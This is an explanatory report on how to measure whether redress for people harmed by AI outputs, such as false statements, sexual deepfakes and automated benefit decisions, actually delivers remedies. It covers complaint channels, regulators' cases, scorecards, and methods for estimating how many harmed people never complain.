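# Measuring whether redress for people harmed by AI outputs works

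## What redress for AI harm is and how its success can be measured

Redress is the process by which a harmed person seeks, and may obtain, a remedy. A remedy is whatever puts the harm right, such as taking down an image, correcting a false statement, reversing a decision or paying compensation. For example, a chatbot may state that an innocent person has a criminal record, an image generator may make a sexual picture of someone without their consent, or an automated system may stop a family's benefits. Many of the organisations that run these systems offer some way to complain, but a complaint form can work without the complaints leading to remedies. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) recommends judging responsible AI by whether people can challenge a decision and obtain a remedy.

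### One case from harm to remedy

In this invented case, an online directory of health practitioners uses a language model rented from another company to write a short profile of everyone it lists. On 10 February, it publishes a profile falsely stating that Ruth Keller, a physiotherapist, lost her licence for billing fraud. The harm starts then, before she knows about the profile.

Keller learns of it on 17 March, when a patient cancels and tells her why. The directory's help page is only for account holders, so she has to search for another channel, and finds a form for reporting errors in a listing. On 19 March she files her complaint with an extract from the professional register and gets an automatic acknowledgement within the hour. Triage software, which sorts complaints by type and urgency, puts hers in the queue for disputed customer reviews. On 26 March an employee decides against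 her because the profile draws on public sources. Keller appeals. A second employee checks the register and reverses the decision on 9 April, and the directory provides the remedy a day later by deleting the sentence.

On 20 May the directory regenerates its profiles with a newer version of the model, and the fraud claim comes back. Keller complains again. From 2 June the directory blocks the claim and checks every statement about a licence against the register. In December the profile is still free of the claim, but nobody has compensated Keller for the income she lost.

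The stages are the harm, learning of it, finding a channel, filing, triage, decision, appeal, remedy, and the remedy lasting. Keller was persistent and had a document that settled the matter. If someone gives up after the first rejection, the directory's files show only a closed complaint, and they contain no record of people who never hear about their profile.

### Two kinds of harmed people

Some outputs harm the people they are about, such as Keller or a teenager whose face appears in a generated sexual image. These people have often never used the system that harmed them. They have no account or contract with the company, and nobody notifies them, so they may not learn of the harm for a long time.

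Other people, such as benefits claimants, job applicants and owners of closed accounts, are harmed by decisions that automated systems make about them. The organisation has their details, and they usually feel the effect quickly. But they may not know that software was involved, which makes it hard to say what went wrong.

The law can treat different AI harms very differently within one jurisdiction. In North Carolina, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a person realistically depicted in an AI-made sexual image can sue for damages and for an order to destroy the image. A benefits claimant in the same state can use the ordinary appeal against a public assistance decision, but has no AI-specific right to learn that the agency used AI, to challenge its role or to have an AI-related error corrected. The agency has a duty to give notice, but the claimant cannot enforce it.

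### Who owes the harmed person an answer

Up to three organisations may be involved in one harmful output. The developer builds the model, the deployer uses it and answers complaints about its outputs, and a hosting platform carries the output if somebody posts it there. In Keller's case, the model company is the developer and the directory is the deployer. If a competitor shared a screenshot of her profile on a social network, that network would be the hosting platform.

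The standard reference on who should remedy a harm is the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding text that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under Principle 22, a company that caused or contributed to a harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in providing one. A company that is only directly linked to the harm through a business relationship does not have to provide the remedy itself, though it may take a role. *Access to remedy and the technology sector*, from the UN human rights office's B-Tech project, applies the same distinction to technology companies. Every company involved in a harm therefore has a reason to describe itself as only linked to it.

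The way firms assemble AI products makes that position easy to defend. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that an update to a base model can carry new errors into a product without the deployer knowing of the change or being able to undo it. The deployer can then blame the update, while the developer blames how the deployer built the model into its product. Few firms keep records that would settle the argument, and the harmed person may go from one support desk to the next. Hopkins and colleagues describe the mechanism but do not count how often this happens.

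Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, analysed 43 disputes over AI systems and found that denying responsibility was a recurring response. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, was sued for alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. It argued that it merely supplied software and that employers made the hiring decisions, but the court rejected this argument. Air Canada told a customer misinformed by its chatbot that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The 43 cases all attracted public attention, so they show which defences companies use but not how common those defences are in everyday complaints.

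Courts have begun to close off one of these ways of avoiding liability. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court held Google directly liable after its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). Google had argued that it did not adopt third-party content as its own. That mattered because German law protects a passive conduit unless someone has notified it of an obvious violation and it has failed to act (UTS, 2026). The court found that the summaries were new statements in Google's own words. It also reasoned that treating them like search results would leave victims without any legal remedy (PPC Land, *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*), since they could sue neither the third-party website nor Google (Canadian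 Lawyer, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The order is an interim injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

A company that counts as the author of a statement is responsible for it before anyone complains, but a host's duty to act begins only with a complaint. A claimant who cannot find the host's complaint channel therefore has no claim.

### The routes

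A harmed person usually starts with an internal complaint to the deployer or the platform, which costs little and can be quick. Companies largely set the rules for these channels themselves. *The Wild West of Company-Level Grievance Mechanisms* (Laplante, 2023) draws on a six-year study of company complaint mechanisms for human rights grievances. The study covered all industries, not only AI, and found that the number of these mechanisms had grown while governments exercised virtually no oversight of them.

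In an internal appeal, the organisation that made a decision reviews it, and how much this adds depends on who does the review. In the municipality that *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined, staff sort complaints about an algorithm-supported decision by department, then pass each one to the caseworker responsible for the case. The municipality did not track error rates, so a fault affecting hundreds of residents could look like hundreds of unrelated complaints.

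The next step is a body outside the organisation, such as an ombudsman or an out-of-court dispute settlement body. The latter reviews platforms' decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act, the law on how online services handle illegal content and complaints, but its rulings do not bind the platform. The reason for having such bodies is that a company cannot legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide the outcome alone, according to the commentary to Principle 31 of the UN text, which Shift's *Pillar 3* reprints.

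A regulator can investigate and order changes, but its first concern is whether the company complies with the law, and a complaint may bring the complainant nothing. The EU AI Act, for example, contains a right to complain to a market surveillance authority (Article 85) and a right to an explanation (Article 86), but no redress mechanism for individuals, as *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) observes.

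Courts have the strongest powers, including injunctions and damages, but are the slowest and most expensive route. In July 2026 Google lost its bid to end a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements from its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling lets the case proceed but does not grant Starbuck a remedy.

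The sequence runs from cheap and informal to costly and formal, but claimants do not always have to follow it. Under the UN principles, a company's own mechanism must not block access to the courts. Organisations sometimes argue that claimants must exhaust their internal procedures first, as an Arkansas state agency did when residents sued over an algorithm that had cut their home-care hours. The state's Supreme Court disagreed, as Pi and colleagues record.

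### The kinds of remedy

International human rights law recognises five forms of reparation. *Human rights and transnational corporations and other business enterprises* (2017), a report by the United Nations' expert working group on the subject, uses them as a reference point for harm by companies. Restitution returns the person to their position before the harm, which for AI can mean removing an image, correcting a statement, or reversing a decision and paying the arrears. Compensation is money for losses, including those with no market price, such as distress. Rehabilitation is support such as medical or psychological care. Satisfaction includes apologies and public acknowledgement. Guarantees of non-repetition are changes that stop the harm from happening again, such as adding a filter, correcting a data source or withdrawing a system.

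One remedy seldom addresses the whole harm. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish recourse, which halts the harm; repair, which corrects it; reparation, which compensates for it; and prevention, which stops it before it occurs. Deleting the sentence about Keller halted and corrected the harm for forty days, and the register check prevented the next instance. Keller received no reparation, which may be common, although *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) counted 53 cases in which AI companies paid compensation.

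Remedies also depend on the route a claimant takes. The UN working group notes that courts should be able to prevent, redress and deter harm, while a company's complaint mechanism may only be able to prevent or redress it, so a claimant who wants the company penalised has to use another route.

### The United Nations effectiveness criteria

Principle 31 contains the best-known test of a complaint mechanism outside the courts. It came out of five pilot projects, which are described in Shift's *Piloting principles for effective company stakeholders grievance mechanisms*. The B-Tech paper recommends the same eight criteria for the technology sector, although the principle was not written with AI in mind. The first seven apply to every non-judicial mechanism, and the eighth applies only to those that companies help to run. The right-hand column below gives an assessment of what a researcher could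 establish without access to the operator's files.

| Criterion | What it requires | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Users trust the mechanism, and someone answers for its fair conduct | Who runs it, if the operator publishes this; trust only through a survey |
| Accessible | The people it serves know about it and get help with barriers such as language, cost or fear of reprisal | Most of it: anyone can try the form, count the languages and see whether it demands an account. Awareness needs a survey |
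| Predictable | A clear procedure with a time frame for each stage and known types of outcome | The published procedure; whether staff follow it only by filing complaints or asking claimants |
| Equitable | Claimants have reasonable access to information, advice and expertise | Partly, from the guidance on offer and the reasons in decision letters that claimants share |
| Transparent | Claimants hear how their case is going, and the public learns how the mechanism performs | Published figures, or their absence; updates to claimants only through the claimants |
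| Rights-compatible | Outcomes and remedies accord with human rights | Very little without case files or follow-up with claimants |
| A source of continuous learning | The operator studies complaints in order to prevent further harm | Little, though the return of the same harm is a bad sign |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | The operator consults affected groups and seeks agreed solutions | Only what the operator or those groups report |

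The criteria that outsiders can check most easily concern the early stages of the process. Rights-compatibility, which bears most directly on what the claimant ends up with, is among the hardest to check. This follows from the purpose of the list, since under Principle 31 a mechanism is assessed as a means of reaching a remedy, as the legal scholar Scheltema notes. The United Nations working group went further, observing that the Guiding Principles do not explain what an effective remedy is and that an effective process may not produce an effective outcome. A mechanism could therefore do well on most of the eight criteria and still provide little remedy.

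### Access, process and outcome measures

The commentary to Principle 26 divides the remedial process into access, procedures and outcome. Measures of redress fall into the same three families.

Access measures show whether harmed people can reach and use a channel. An example is the share of test participants without an account who manage to file a complaint. Process measures show whether the operator handles complaints according to its procedure, for instance the share that receive a decision within the time limit that the law or the operator has set. Outcome measures show whether the harm was put right. The broadest of them is the harmed-person remedy rate:

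harmed-person remedy rate = people who received a lasting remedy ÷ all people harmed, including those who never complained

Suppose the directory published false licence claims about 400 practitioners. Of these, 100 find out and file complaints, all without difficulty. The directory decides every complaint within its 14-day limit and upholds 60. In 20 of the 60 cases, the claim later reappears and stays up. The access measure is 100% because everyone who tried to file succeeded, and the process measure is 100% because every complaint was decided on time. The harmed-person remedy rate is 40 out of 400, or 10%.

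A single complaint can also yield very different figures for speed. Keller got a reply within an hour, which is a process measure. The outcome measures are the 22 days from filing to the first deletion and the 75 days to a deletion that lasted.

The United Nations working group would judge redress partly by the harmed person's own view and partly by what an informed and empowered person would regard as effective. It wants the second standard because harmed people may have learned to expect little, since they lack information or face a much stronger opponent, and some may expect too much. A satisfaction survey alone is not enough, and neither is the word of the institution responsible. After deepfake images targeted pupils at Westfield High School in New Jersey, school officials suggested that the images had been deleted and were no longer circulating. Pi and colleagues say this statement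 downplayed the harm, since the damage to the pupils continued.

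## Why ease of filing says little about results

Most public assessments of complaint channels cover only whether a channel exists, whether people can find it and how much effort it takes to use, which are the easiest things for outsiders to check.

### A review of reporting forms

Since 19 May 2026, US law has required platforms to offer a way to report sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. To see which companies were ready, the publication Indicator checked the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May. By the deadline it had found some mechanism on all but Apple, whose App Store lets logged-in users report an app for pornography but has no specific option for AI-made intimate images.

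The 15 mechanisms differ in how easy they are to find and use. On Bluesky, a user has to log in and choose "Adult content" before the option for deepfakes appears. The reviewers tried several paths inside Snap's app and found no such option. On TikTok and YouTube, they found dedicated forms on the web but none in the app. For five of the 16 services, including Apple, they found no link that works without an account, and the person in a generated image may not have one. Two of those companies said they would open a route that doesn't require an account on 19 May.

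These findings cover only access to reporting. Indicator describes a reporting form as "only the first step". It says victims must also be able to find the form through a search engine, where ads for paid removal services can push it down the page, and the platform must handle the report correctly and remove identical copies. Some images circulate in private groups through disappearing messages, so the victim never sees anything to report. The review did not test how platforms handled reports or copies. X is among the 15 platforms with a reporting mechanism, but when researchers reported deepfake nudes through its channel for such images in 2024, before the law applied, it failed to remove them.

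### Scorecards for companies and governments

Published scorecards cover far more organisations than a review of forms can, but they also measure redress mainly by what organisations have set up or disclosed. The best-known figures on company complaint channels come from the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Access to grievance mechanisms without trust and ownership hinders just remedies*, which reports results from its 2023 human rights benchmark. These figures cover complaint channels in general, not those for AI harm in particular.

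In 2023, 91% of the companies had a complaint channel for all their workers, up from 83% in 2017, and 76% had one for people outside the company, up from 46%. Both figures measure access, meaning only whether a company provides a channel.

In the benchmark, only 5% of companies are rated as making sure that affected people trust the channel. A company counts towards the 5% if it discloses how it handles complaints, how long this takes and what outcome a claimant can expect. The figure is therefore a process measure, based on published procedure rather than on what staff do or whether affected people say they trust the channel. The share of companies that involve users in designing and improving the channel, 10%, is also a process measure.

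The World Benchmarking Alliance comes closest to measuring outcomes when it notes that four of its ten best performers clearly describe their procedures and time frames and also share information about the outcomes achieved. Even this finding depends only on what companies publish, so a company that fully reported a poor record would still meet the test.

The other scorecard, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), assesses whether governments in 135 countries and jurisdictions govern AI in ways that protect rights and serve the people most exposed to harm. For each country's AI policies, it records, among other things, whether the rules are binding, who implements them, and whether there is a plan, a budget and monitoring. The average score is about 35 out of 100. Where a framework is active, the index found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases,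 and in 45% of cases in the Global South.

The index deserves credit for checking whether countries implement their laws, which is a more demanding test than whether the laws exist. But implementation is still a process measure of redress and doesn't show what claimants receive. Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation that funds work on AI, warns in a foreword of a point at which "Recognition begins to stand in for remedy." Adams and colleagues state that they do not directly assess individual AI systems or the conduct of AI companies. A country could therefore have a binding rule, a body to enforce it and a budget, while nobody knows how many harmed people obtained a remedy.

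### The European Commission's case against Meta

Unlike the compilers of a scorecard, a regulator can demand internal documents, threaten a fine and make a company's promises binding. When the European Commission used these powers on Meta's complaint channels, the result was a list of improvements to the forms.

The European Commission's case against Meta concerns all kinds of illegal content on Facebook and Instagram, whether or not AI produced it. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give people an easy way to report illegal content and an internal system for complaining about moderation decisions, such as the removal of a post. The Commission opened proceedings on 30 April 2024. On 24 October 2025 it reached the preliminary view that Meta had breached both requirements, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*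 (2025).

The Commission reasoned that the reporting process was so long and demanding that many users gave up, so the platform never learned of the content and could not remove it (Ströbele Romero (2026), *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*). On appeals, the Commission objected that users could not explain why they disagreed or attach evidence, such as a document proving that a Facebook page was theirs.

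*Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta disputed that it had broken the law but kept negotiating. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's commitments binding and gave the company four months to implement them. Meta avoided a possible fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. The fullest account of the terms is The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The last column below classifies each commitment by the three families of measures.

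| Commitment | Change for the user | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting tool within two clicks | Previously 11 to 20 clicks | Access |
| Link and name filled in for signed-in users | Less to copy and type | Access |
| Common categories of illegal content to choose from | No need to give a legal explanation | Access |
| Reports of illegal content kept apart from reports of breaches of Meta's own rules | Less chance of using the wrong form | Access |
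| No emotionally manipulative wording | No prompt to consult a lawyer before reporting | Access |
| Text box for appeals | The user can explain the objection | Process |
| Up to three files with an appeal | The user can supply evidence | Process |

None of these commitments concerns results. The text box and the files come closest, because a reviewer who has proof of ownership can correct a mistake that would otherwise stand. But Meta has committed to accept the files, not to have a person read them. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored documents online censorship, wants Meta to explain who examines the evidence and how much of that work is automated. She also wants the Commission to press Meta to set clear deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions.

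AI may be involved in this case through automation. Ströbele Romero writes that unjustified account suspensions are a large problem, possibly because Meta automates its moderation and apparently its complaint handling too. Repro Uncensored documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries, and says that account holders describe their attempts to get redress under the Digital Services Act as largely unsuccessful. People whose accounts came back quickly had little reason to contact the organisation, so we can't estimate from its files how often appeals fail. The users who did contact it are most concerned about what happens after filing.

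It would be unfair to fault the Commission for settling the case it had brought, because its objections were about the design of the tools and the commitments address them. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the commitments make the processes "easier, faster and clearer", a description that does not cover how complaints end. The Commission also told Ströbele Romero that closing the proceedings does not mean it has found Meta compliant with every rule on reporting content.

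Three days later, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) judged the same company differently, starting from the harm. Millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram generated billions of impressions in the EU, and some used AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures. The Commission's preliminary view is that Meta's measures against these advertisements were not effective and that Meta gave users no adequate tools for reporting them. The Commission suggests fixes that include easier bulk reporting of suspected scams and better training for the human reviewers who must recognise and act on them. Meta can still contest these findings. A better reporting form alone would not satisfy the regulator if the advertisements kept running.

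### What access measures are good for

Where people obtain a remedy only by complaining, the harmed-person remedy rate is the product of two shares:

harmed-person remedy rate = share of harmed people who file × share of those filers who receive a lasting remedy

For the directory's 400 practitioners, the rate was 25% × 40% = 10%. The rate cannot exceed the first share, so if only eight people had found the form, it would have been at most 2%, however carefully the directory treated them. A researcher who ignores access will miss this cause of a low rate.

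Access is also easy to check. Indicator covered 16 services in about a week without seeing any case files. A regulator can write "two clicks" into a binding commitment, and anyone with a phone can later verify it. Checking whether an outcome was fair is harder, because it takes case files, a reviewer and some agreement about what the right answer was.

Difficult forms also put people off, probably some more than others. A company's lawyer will get through 20 clicks and a demand for a legal explanation, while a frightened teenager may stop at the suggestion to consult a lawyer first. *Navigating Grievance Mechanisms* (Romis, Brodeur and Aarons, 2026), an Oxfam guide to company complaint channels, describes similar obstacles in supply chains, including poor communication, language barriers and fear of retaliation. Some of the people with the strongest claims probably never file.

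### How an easy channel can remedy almost nobody

The share of complaints that lead to a remedy can be close to zero however many harmed people complain. Suppose the directory replaces its error form with a two-click button on every profile, and 300 of the 400 practitioners now complain. Triage software closes 294 of the complaints on the ground that the profile draws on public sources. The other six people persist until an employee checks the register and deletes the claim. Three quarters of those harmed have used the channel, and most of them would probably agree that it was easy, but the harmed-person remedy rate is 6 out of 400, or 1.5%, down from 10% with the old form.

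A complaint button does not determine who reads the complaint, what evidence they can see or whether they can change the output. A help desk may be unable to change what a model generates if its company only rents the model. Making the button easier to find may even reduce the attention each case receives, if complaints triple and the number of staff stays the same.

Internal targets can also hide the problem from the operator. Romis and colleagues argue that many companies run complaint channels as a compliance exercise, count the grievances received or resolved, and prioritize closing cases over providing remedies. In the directory's records, all 294 automated rejections would count as closed cases. Their Oxfam guide draws on documents and interviews with representatives of about six complaint schemes, none chosen for handling AI harm, so it explains how this happens but not how common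 it is.

### Why better access can lower the success rate

The share of complaints that succeed is also an unreliable measure of results, because it depends on who complains. A difficult form discourages people with weak cases along with many who have good ones, and an easy form lets both in.

Suppose this time that the directory examines every complaint, both before and after it introduces the button. Once the button exists, some practitioners use it to object to true statements, such as a report of a real suspension that they would rather patients did not see. The figures below are invented. In this example, each harmed person files at most once and every remedy lasts.

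| | Difficult form | Two-click button |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 400 | 400 |
| Complaints filed | 100 | 500 |
| Valid complaints | 80 | 200 |
| Complaints upheld, all valid | 60 | 150 |
| Success rate (upheld ÷ filed) | 60% | 30% |
| Wrongful rejection rate | 25% | 25% |
| Harmed-person remedy rate | 15% | 37.5% |

The success rate halves, although the directory treats valid complaints as well as before and corrects two and a half times as many profiles. A journalist comparing the two years would report a collapse, so a company worried about that headline would have a reason to keep its complaint form difficult to use.

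Staff may make more mistakes when they must read 500 complaints instead of 100. In this example, though, the button would help fewer people than the old form only if the directory upheld fewer than 60 of the 200 valid complaints, a wrongful rejection rate above 70%. People whose valid complaints were rejected because of the heavier workload would still have a fair objection.

A high success rate can also mislead, since a platform that removed content too readily would uphold nearly every complaint, including invalid ones. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the new US law on intimate images pushes platforms to remove whatever people report, because it combines a short deadline and large fines with immunity for removing the wrong thing in good faith. She fears that people will use reports against trans people, and against sex workers who consented to their images.

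## Counting the people harmed, including those who never complain

Calculating the harmed-person remedy rate requires the number of people harmed. Many of those people never complain, so a deployer's files do not contain that number and a researcher has to estimate it. The estimate depends heavily on exactly what the researcher counts.

### What to count

Suppose someone uses an image generator to make 30 sexual images of five pupils at one school and posts them online. The platform deletes 26 of the images, but one image each of four pupils stays up. The platform has remedied 87% of the harm if we count outputs, 20% if we count people, and none if we count the whole episode as one incident. The person is the right unit for redress, since a pupil with one image still online still needs a remedy. Some people suffer several harms in a year. The simplest rule is to count each person once, and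 to treat them as remedied only when no known instance of harm remains.

The definition of harm can matter even more. For *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), Umbach, Henry and Beard surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023. Of these, 22.6% had experienced at least one of five kinds of abuse, such as someone sharing or threatening to share a sexual image of them, and 8.0% said that someone had digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way. An earlier paper by the same team, which they cite, put the share with a deepfake made of them at 1.2%. The widest definition gives almost nineteen times as many victims as the narrowest, so a deployer could greatly raise its remedy rate by choosing its definition after seeing the results.

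The survey and the complaint figures also have to cover the same period. Surveys often ask about everything since the respondent turned 18, while complaint figures usually cover a quarter or a year, and dividing one by the other produces a meaningless rate. People harmed in December also have little time to find out and complain before the year ends. It is cleaner to follow each person harmed in a given year for the same length of time.

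The researcher must decide whose harm counts. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked*, audited all 5,872 sitting members of the national parliaments in the EU and found 138 women and nine men depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. That is 2.5% of members, or one in 14 women and one in 500 men. Shultz counted them whether or not they had complained or even knew about the material. A deployer that surveyed only its own users would miss many people like them.

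### The formula

Splitting the two shares behind the rate, filing and receiving a lasting remedy, into five shows where people drop out:

harmed-person remedy rate = share who know of a channel × share of those who file × share of valid complaints upheld × share of remedies delivered × share that last

A hypothetical platform, much larger than the directory, deploys AI systems that generate images, answer questions about people and close accounts. These systems' outputs and decisions harm 10,000 people in a year.

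| Step | People | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 10,000 | |
| Know of a channel | 4,000 | 40% |
| File a valid complaint | 1,000 | 25% |
| Have the complaint upheld | 600 | 60% |
| Receive the remedy | 480 | 80% |
| Still have the remedy after 90 days | 432 | 90% |

The rate is 40% × 25% × 60% × 80% × 90%, or 4.3%. Each share applies only to the people who reached the previous step, so multiplying them is exact even if the steps are not independent.

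The platform could truthfully announce that it upholds 60% of valid complaints and that 90% of its remedies last. But 9,568 harmed people have no lasting remedy, and 9,000 of them never filed a complaint. Even if the platform handled every complaint perfectly, the share of harmed people with a lasting remedy would only reach 10%. Telling twice as many people about the channel would raise that share to 8.6%, if the newly informed people filed as often and staff handled the extra complaints equally well.

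The formula counts only remedies that follow a complaint. If the platform itself found and permanently corrected the harm to another 2,000 people who had never complained, its harmed-person remedy rate would be 2,432 out of 10,000, or 24.3%. A deployer should get credit for harm it finds and corrects itself, so the basic definition of the rate takes precedence over the formula.

### Population surveys

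The most direct way to find people who never complained is to ask a representative sample of the public. A survey led by RMIT University in Australia asked more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States about AI-generated image abuse, according to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026). Seven percent said that since they turned 18, someone had made or shared an AI-generated image of them without consent, or had threatened to release one.

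A survey cannot count people who don't know that they are victims. In the RMIT survey, 10.2% of men reported the abuse, compared with 3.8% of women. Shultz searched for the material itself and found that women were 33 times as likely as men to be affected, after adjusting for age, prominence and other factors. The two studies cover very different people, and the survey includes threats, so their results need not agree. But surveys may undercount women in particular because, as Umbach and colleagues suggest, perpetrators may share images of women privately among themselves, where the women never see them.

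Surveys can also overcount victims, especially when the harm is rare. Suppose that 1% of 7,200 respondents are real victims and that 2% of the others wrongly say they are victims. The survey would count 72 real victims and about 143 mistaken ones, giving a prevalence of about 3% instead of 1%. Sippy, Enock and colleagues (2024) dealt with a similar problem in *Behind the Deepfake*, when they asked 1,403 UK adults which political deepfakes they had seen. They included invented deepfakes that had never circulated, then subtracted the share of respondents who "remembered" those. This correction is harder to apply to victims, since a question about a fake image of the respondent has no obvious invented counterpart.

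Asking people whether they know a victim doesn't solve the problem. In a survey by the child-protection organisation Thorn (2025), 10% of teenagers said they personally knew someone targeted with a deepfake nude, but a whole class may know the same victim. Also, few victims can tell which company's system made the image, so surveys are better for estimating harm across a country than harm from a single deployer.

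### Sampling outputs and decisions

For a single deployer, it is better to check a random sample of outputs. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, did this from outside the company for Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they collected about two million public Grok conversations at random times of day and kept those in which Grok had generated an image. They could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of these. An AI model flagged 2,643 as sexualised images of real people made on request, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding them lowers the share to 2.94%.

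The small gap between the two percentages reflects only uncertainty about consent, and other uncertainties are larger. The team could not retrieve the images for 1,436 conversations, perhaps because users or X had deleted them. If all of these had been abusive, the share would have been 5.8%. These cases matter for counting remedies because the deleted images may include some that X took down after a complaint. The team also checked the AI model on 200 conversations and found a detection rate of about 98%, or roughly one miss among the 100 conversations that the model had not flagged. One miss is too few for a reliable estimate, but the same rate across all 47,398 unflagged conversations would add about 470 cases and raise the share to 4%.

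The count also depends on the unit. The 1,526 conversations make up 3.05% of those with a generated image, but less than 0.1% of all the Grok conversations collected. The requests came from 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the cases. These figures don't give the number of people depicted. Most conversations (85.9%) targeted one person, but the same person can appear in many of them. Counting the people harmed would require matching faces or names, which is difficult and intrusive. Fontana and colleagues also saw only public conversations, while X and its sister company xAI could sample private ones.

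Sampling is easier for written statements and decisions. The directory could draw 500 profiles at random and check each licence claim against the register, without waiting for a practitioner to complain. An agency whose software refused 50,000 benefit applications could draw 500 refusals at random and have an independent reviewer decide each one again. If 30 were wrong, the agency would estimate that 6% of all the refusals were wrong, affecting 3,000 people, with a likely range of roughly 2,000 to 4,000. The sample must include refusals that nobody appealed, because people who appeal are not typical, and in some fields, such as US health insurance, most people never appeal a denial.

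### Helpline and incident records

Helplines, charities and incident databases already hold lists of harmed people or cases. *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*, from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images, describes hundreds of under-18s who reported sexual images of themselves and said the images were fake or manipulated. Such records give a minimum number of young people who believed this had happened to them, but not a total, and the number may rise simply because more children have heard of the service.

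Incident databases are even less suitable for counting the people harmed. To assemble their 43 disputes, Pi and colleagues searched the public AI Incident Database for words such as "protest", "lawsuit" and "petition", and selected well-documented, high-impact cases. That was sensible for studying how people contest AI, but by design it excludes everyone who was harmed and did nothing about it.

### Estimating the total from two lists

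Researchers can estimate the total number of people harmed from two incomplete lists by checking how many people appear on both. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists mark the animals in one catch, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in the next.

Suppose a deployer knows of 200 people harmed by its image generator, a helpline knows of 150, and ten people appear on both lists. The deployer therefore knows of ten of the helpline's 150 clients, or one in 15. If these clients are typical of everyone harmed, the deployer knows of one in 15 of all of them, so the total is 200 × 15 = 3,000:

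estimated total = (people on list A × people on list B) ÷ people on both lists

The formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small. Chapman's correction adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result, giving (201 × 151) ÷ 11 − 1 = 2,758. Both estimates are far above the 340 different people on the two lists. With only ten people on both lists, though, the 95% range from chance alone is about 1,300 to 4,200.

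The method assumes that being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This assumption often fails, because a persistent, well-informed person may write to everyone, and a helpline may send its callers to the deployer's form. When the same people turn to both, the estimate is too low. Suppose the true total is 6,000 and the lists would share five people by chance. If the helpline refers another five clients who were not already on the deployer's list, the overlap rises to ten and the estimate falls to about 3,000. People who don't know they are victims cannot be on either list, which lowers the estimate further.

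The estimate can also be too high. Someone who gets a quick remedy from the deployer has no reason to ring a helpline, which shrinks the overlap. Two spellings of the same name also shrink it, because the researcher counts one person as two.

According to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025), only 4% of the people who reported intimate image abuse to the Revenge Porn Helpline also reported it to the police. If they were as likely as other victims to go to the police, the true number of victims would be 25 times the number known to the police. But some people probably contact a helpline because they don't want to involve the police, in which case 25 is too high. The 4% figure covers real images as well as AI-generated ones.

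### How many victims report, and why others do not

Umbach and colleagues asked about 3,200 victims what they had done about their most significant experience of image abuse. Of these, 38.8% had reported it to the police or an online safety agency, or had asked a website or search engine to remove the content. Another 14.3% had only told someone they knew, 30.9% had told nobody, and 15.9% preferred not to answer. Among those who answered, about 46% had reported the abuse or requested removal. The survey covers all kinds of image abuse and predates the latest image generators.

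Newer figures for AI-generated images come from an April 2025 survey of 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. Seven percent had appeared in a sexual or intimate deepfake, and 51% of them had gone to the police, as Paul reports in *One in four Brits 'unconcerned' about AI deepfake porn images*. Seven percent of 1,700 is only about 119 people, so the 51% has a margin of error of about nine points even before allowing for mistaken answers. It is also hard to reconcile with the helpline's 4%. The survey respondents and the helpline callers are different groups, and neither figure shows what share complained to the company that ran the generator, which is the share used in the formula.

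Embarrassment was among the most common reasons for staying silent in the English and Welsh survey, along with doubt that anyone would take the offence seriously. That doubt has some basis, since most respondents to the same survey thought crimes such as phone theft were more harmful than a sexual deepfake (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025, *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes*). Some victims in the ten-country survey believed they had no grounds to act because the perpetrator had never posted the image. A man in Mexico kept quiet to avoid looking weak.

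Others may expect little from a complaint because of what happens to people who make one. Among victims who took each action that Umbach and colleagues listed, more found it unhelpful than helpful. Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 victims of intimate image abuse for *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, and the victims described platforms' reporting processes as hostile, opaque and ineffective. Thirteen interviews can't show how widespread this is, but they show why few complaints need not mean that people are content.

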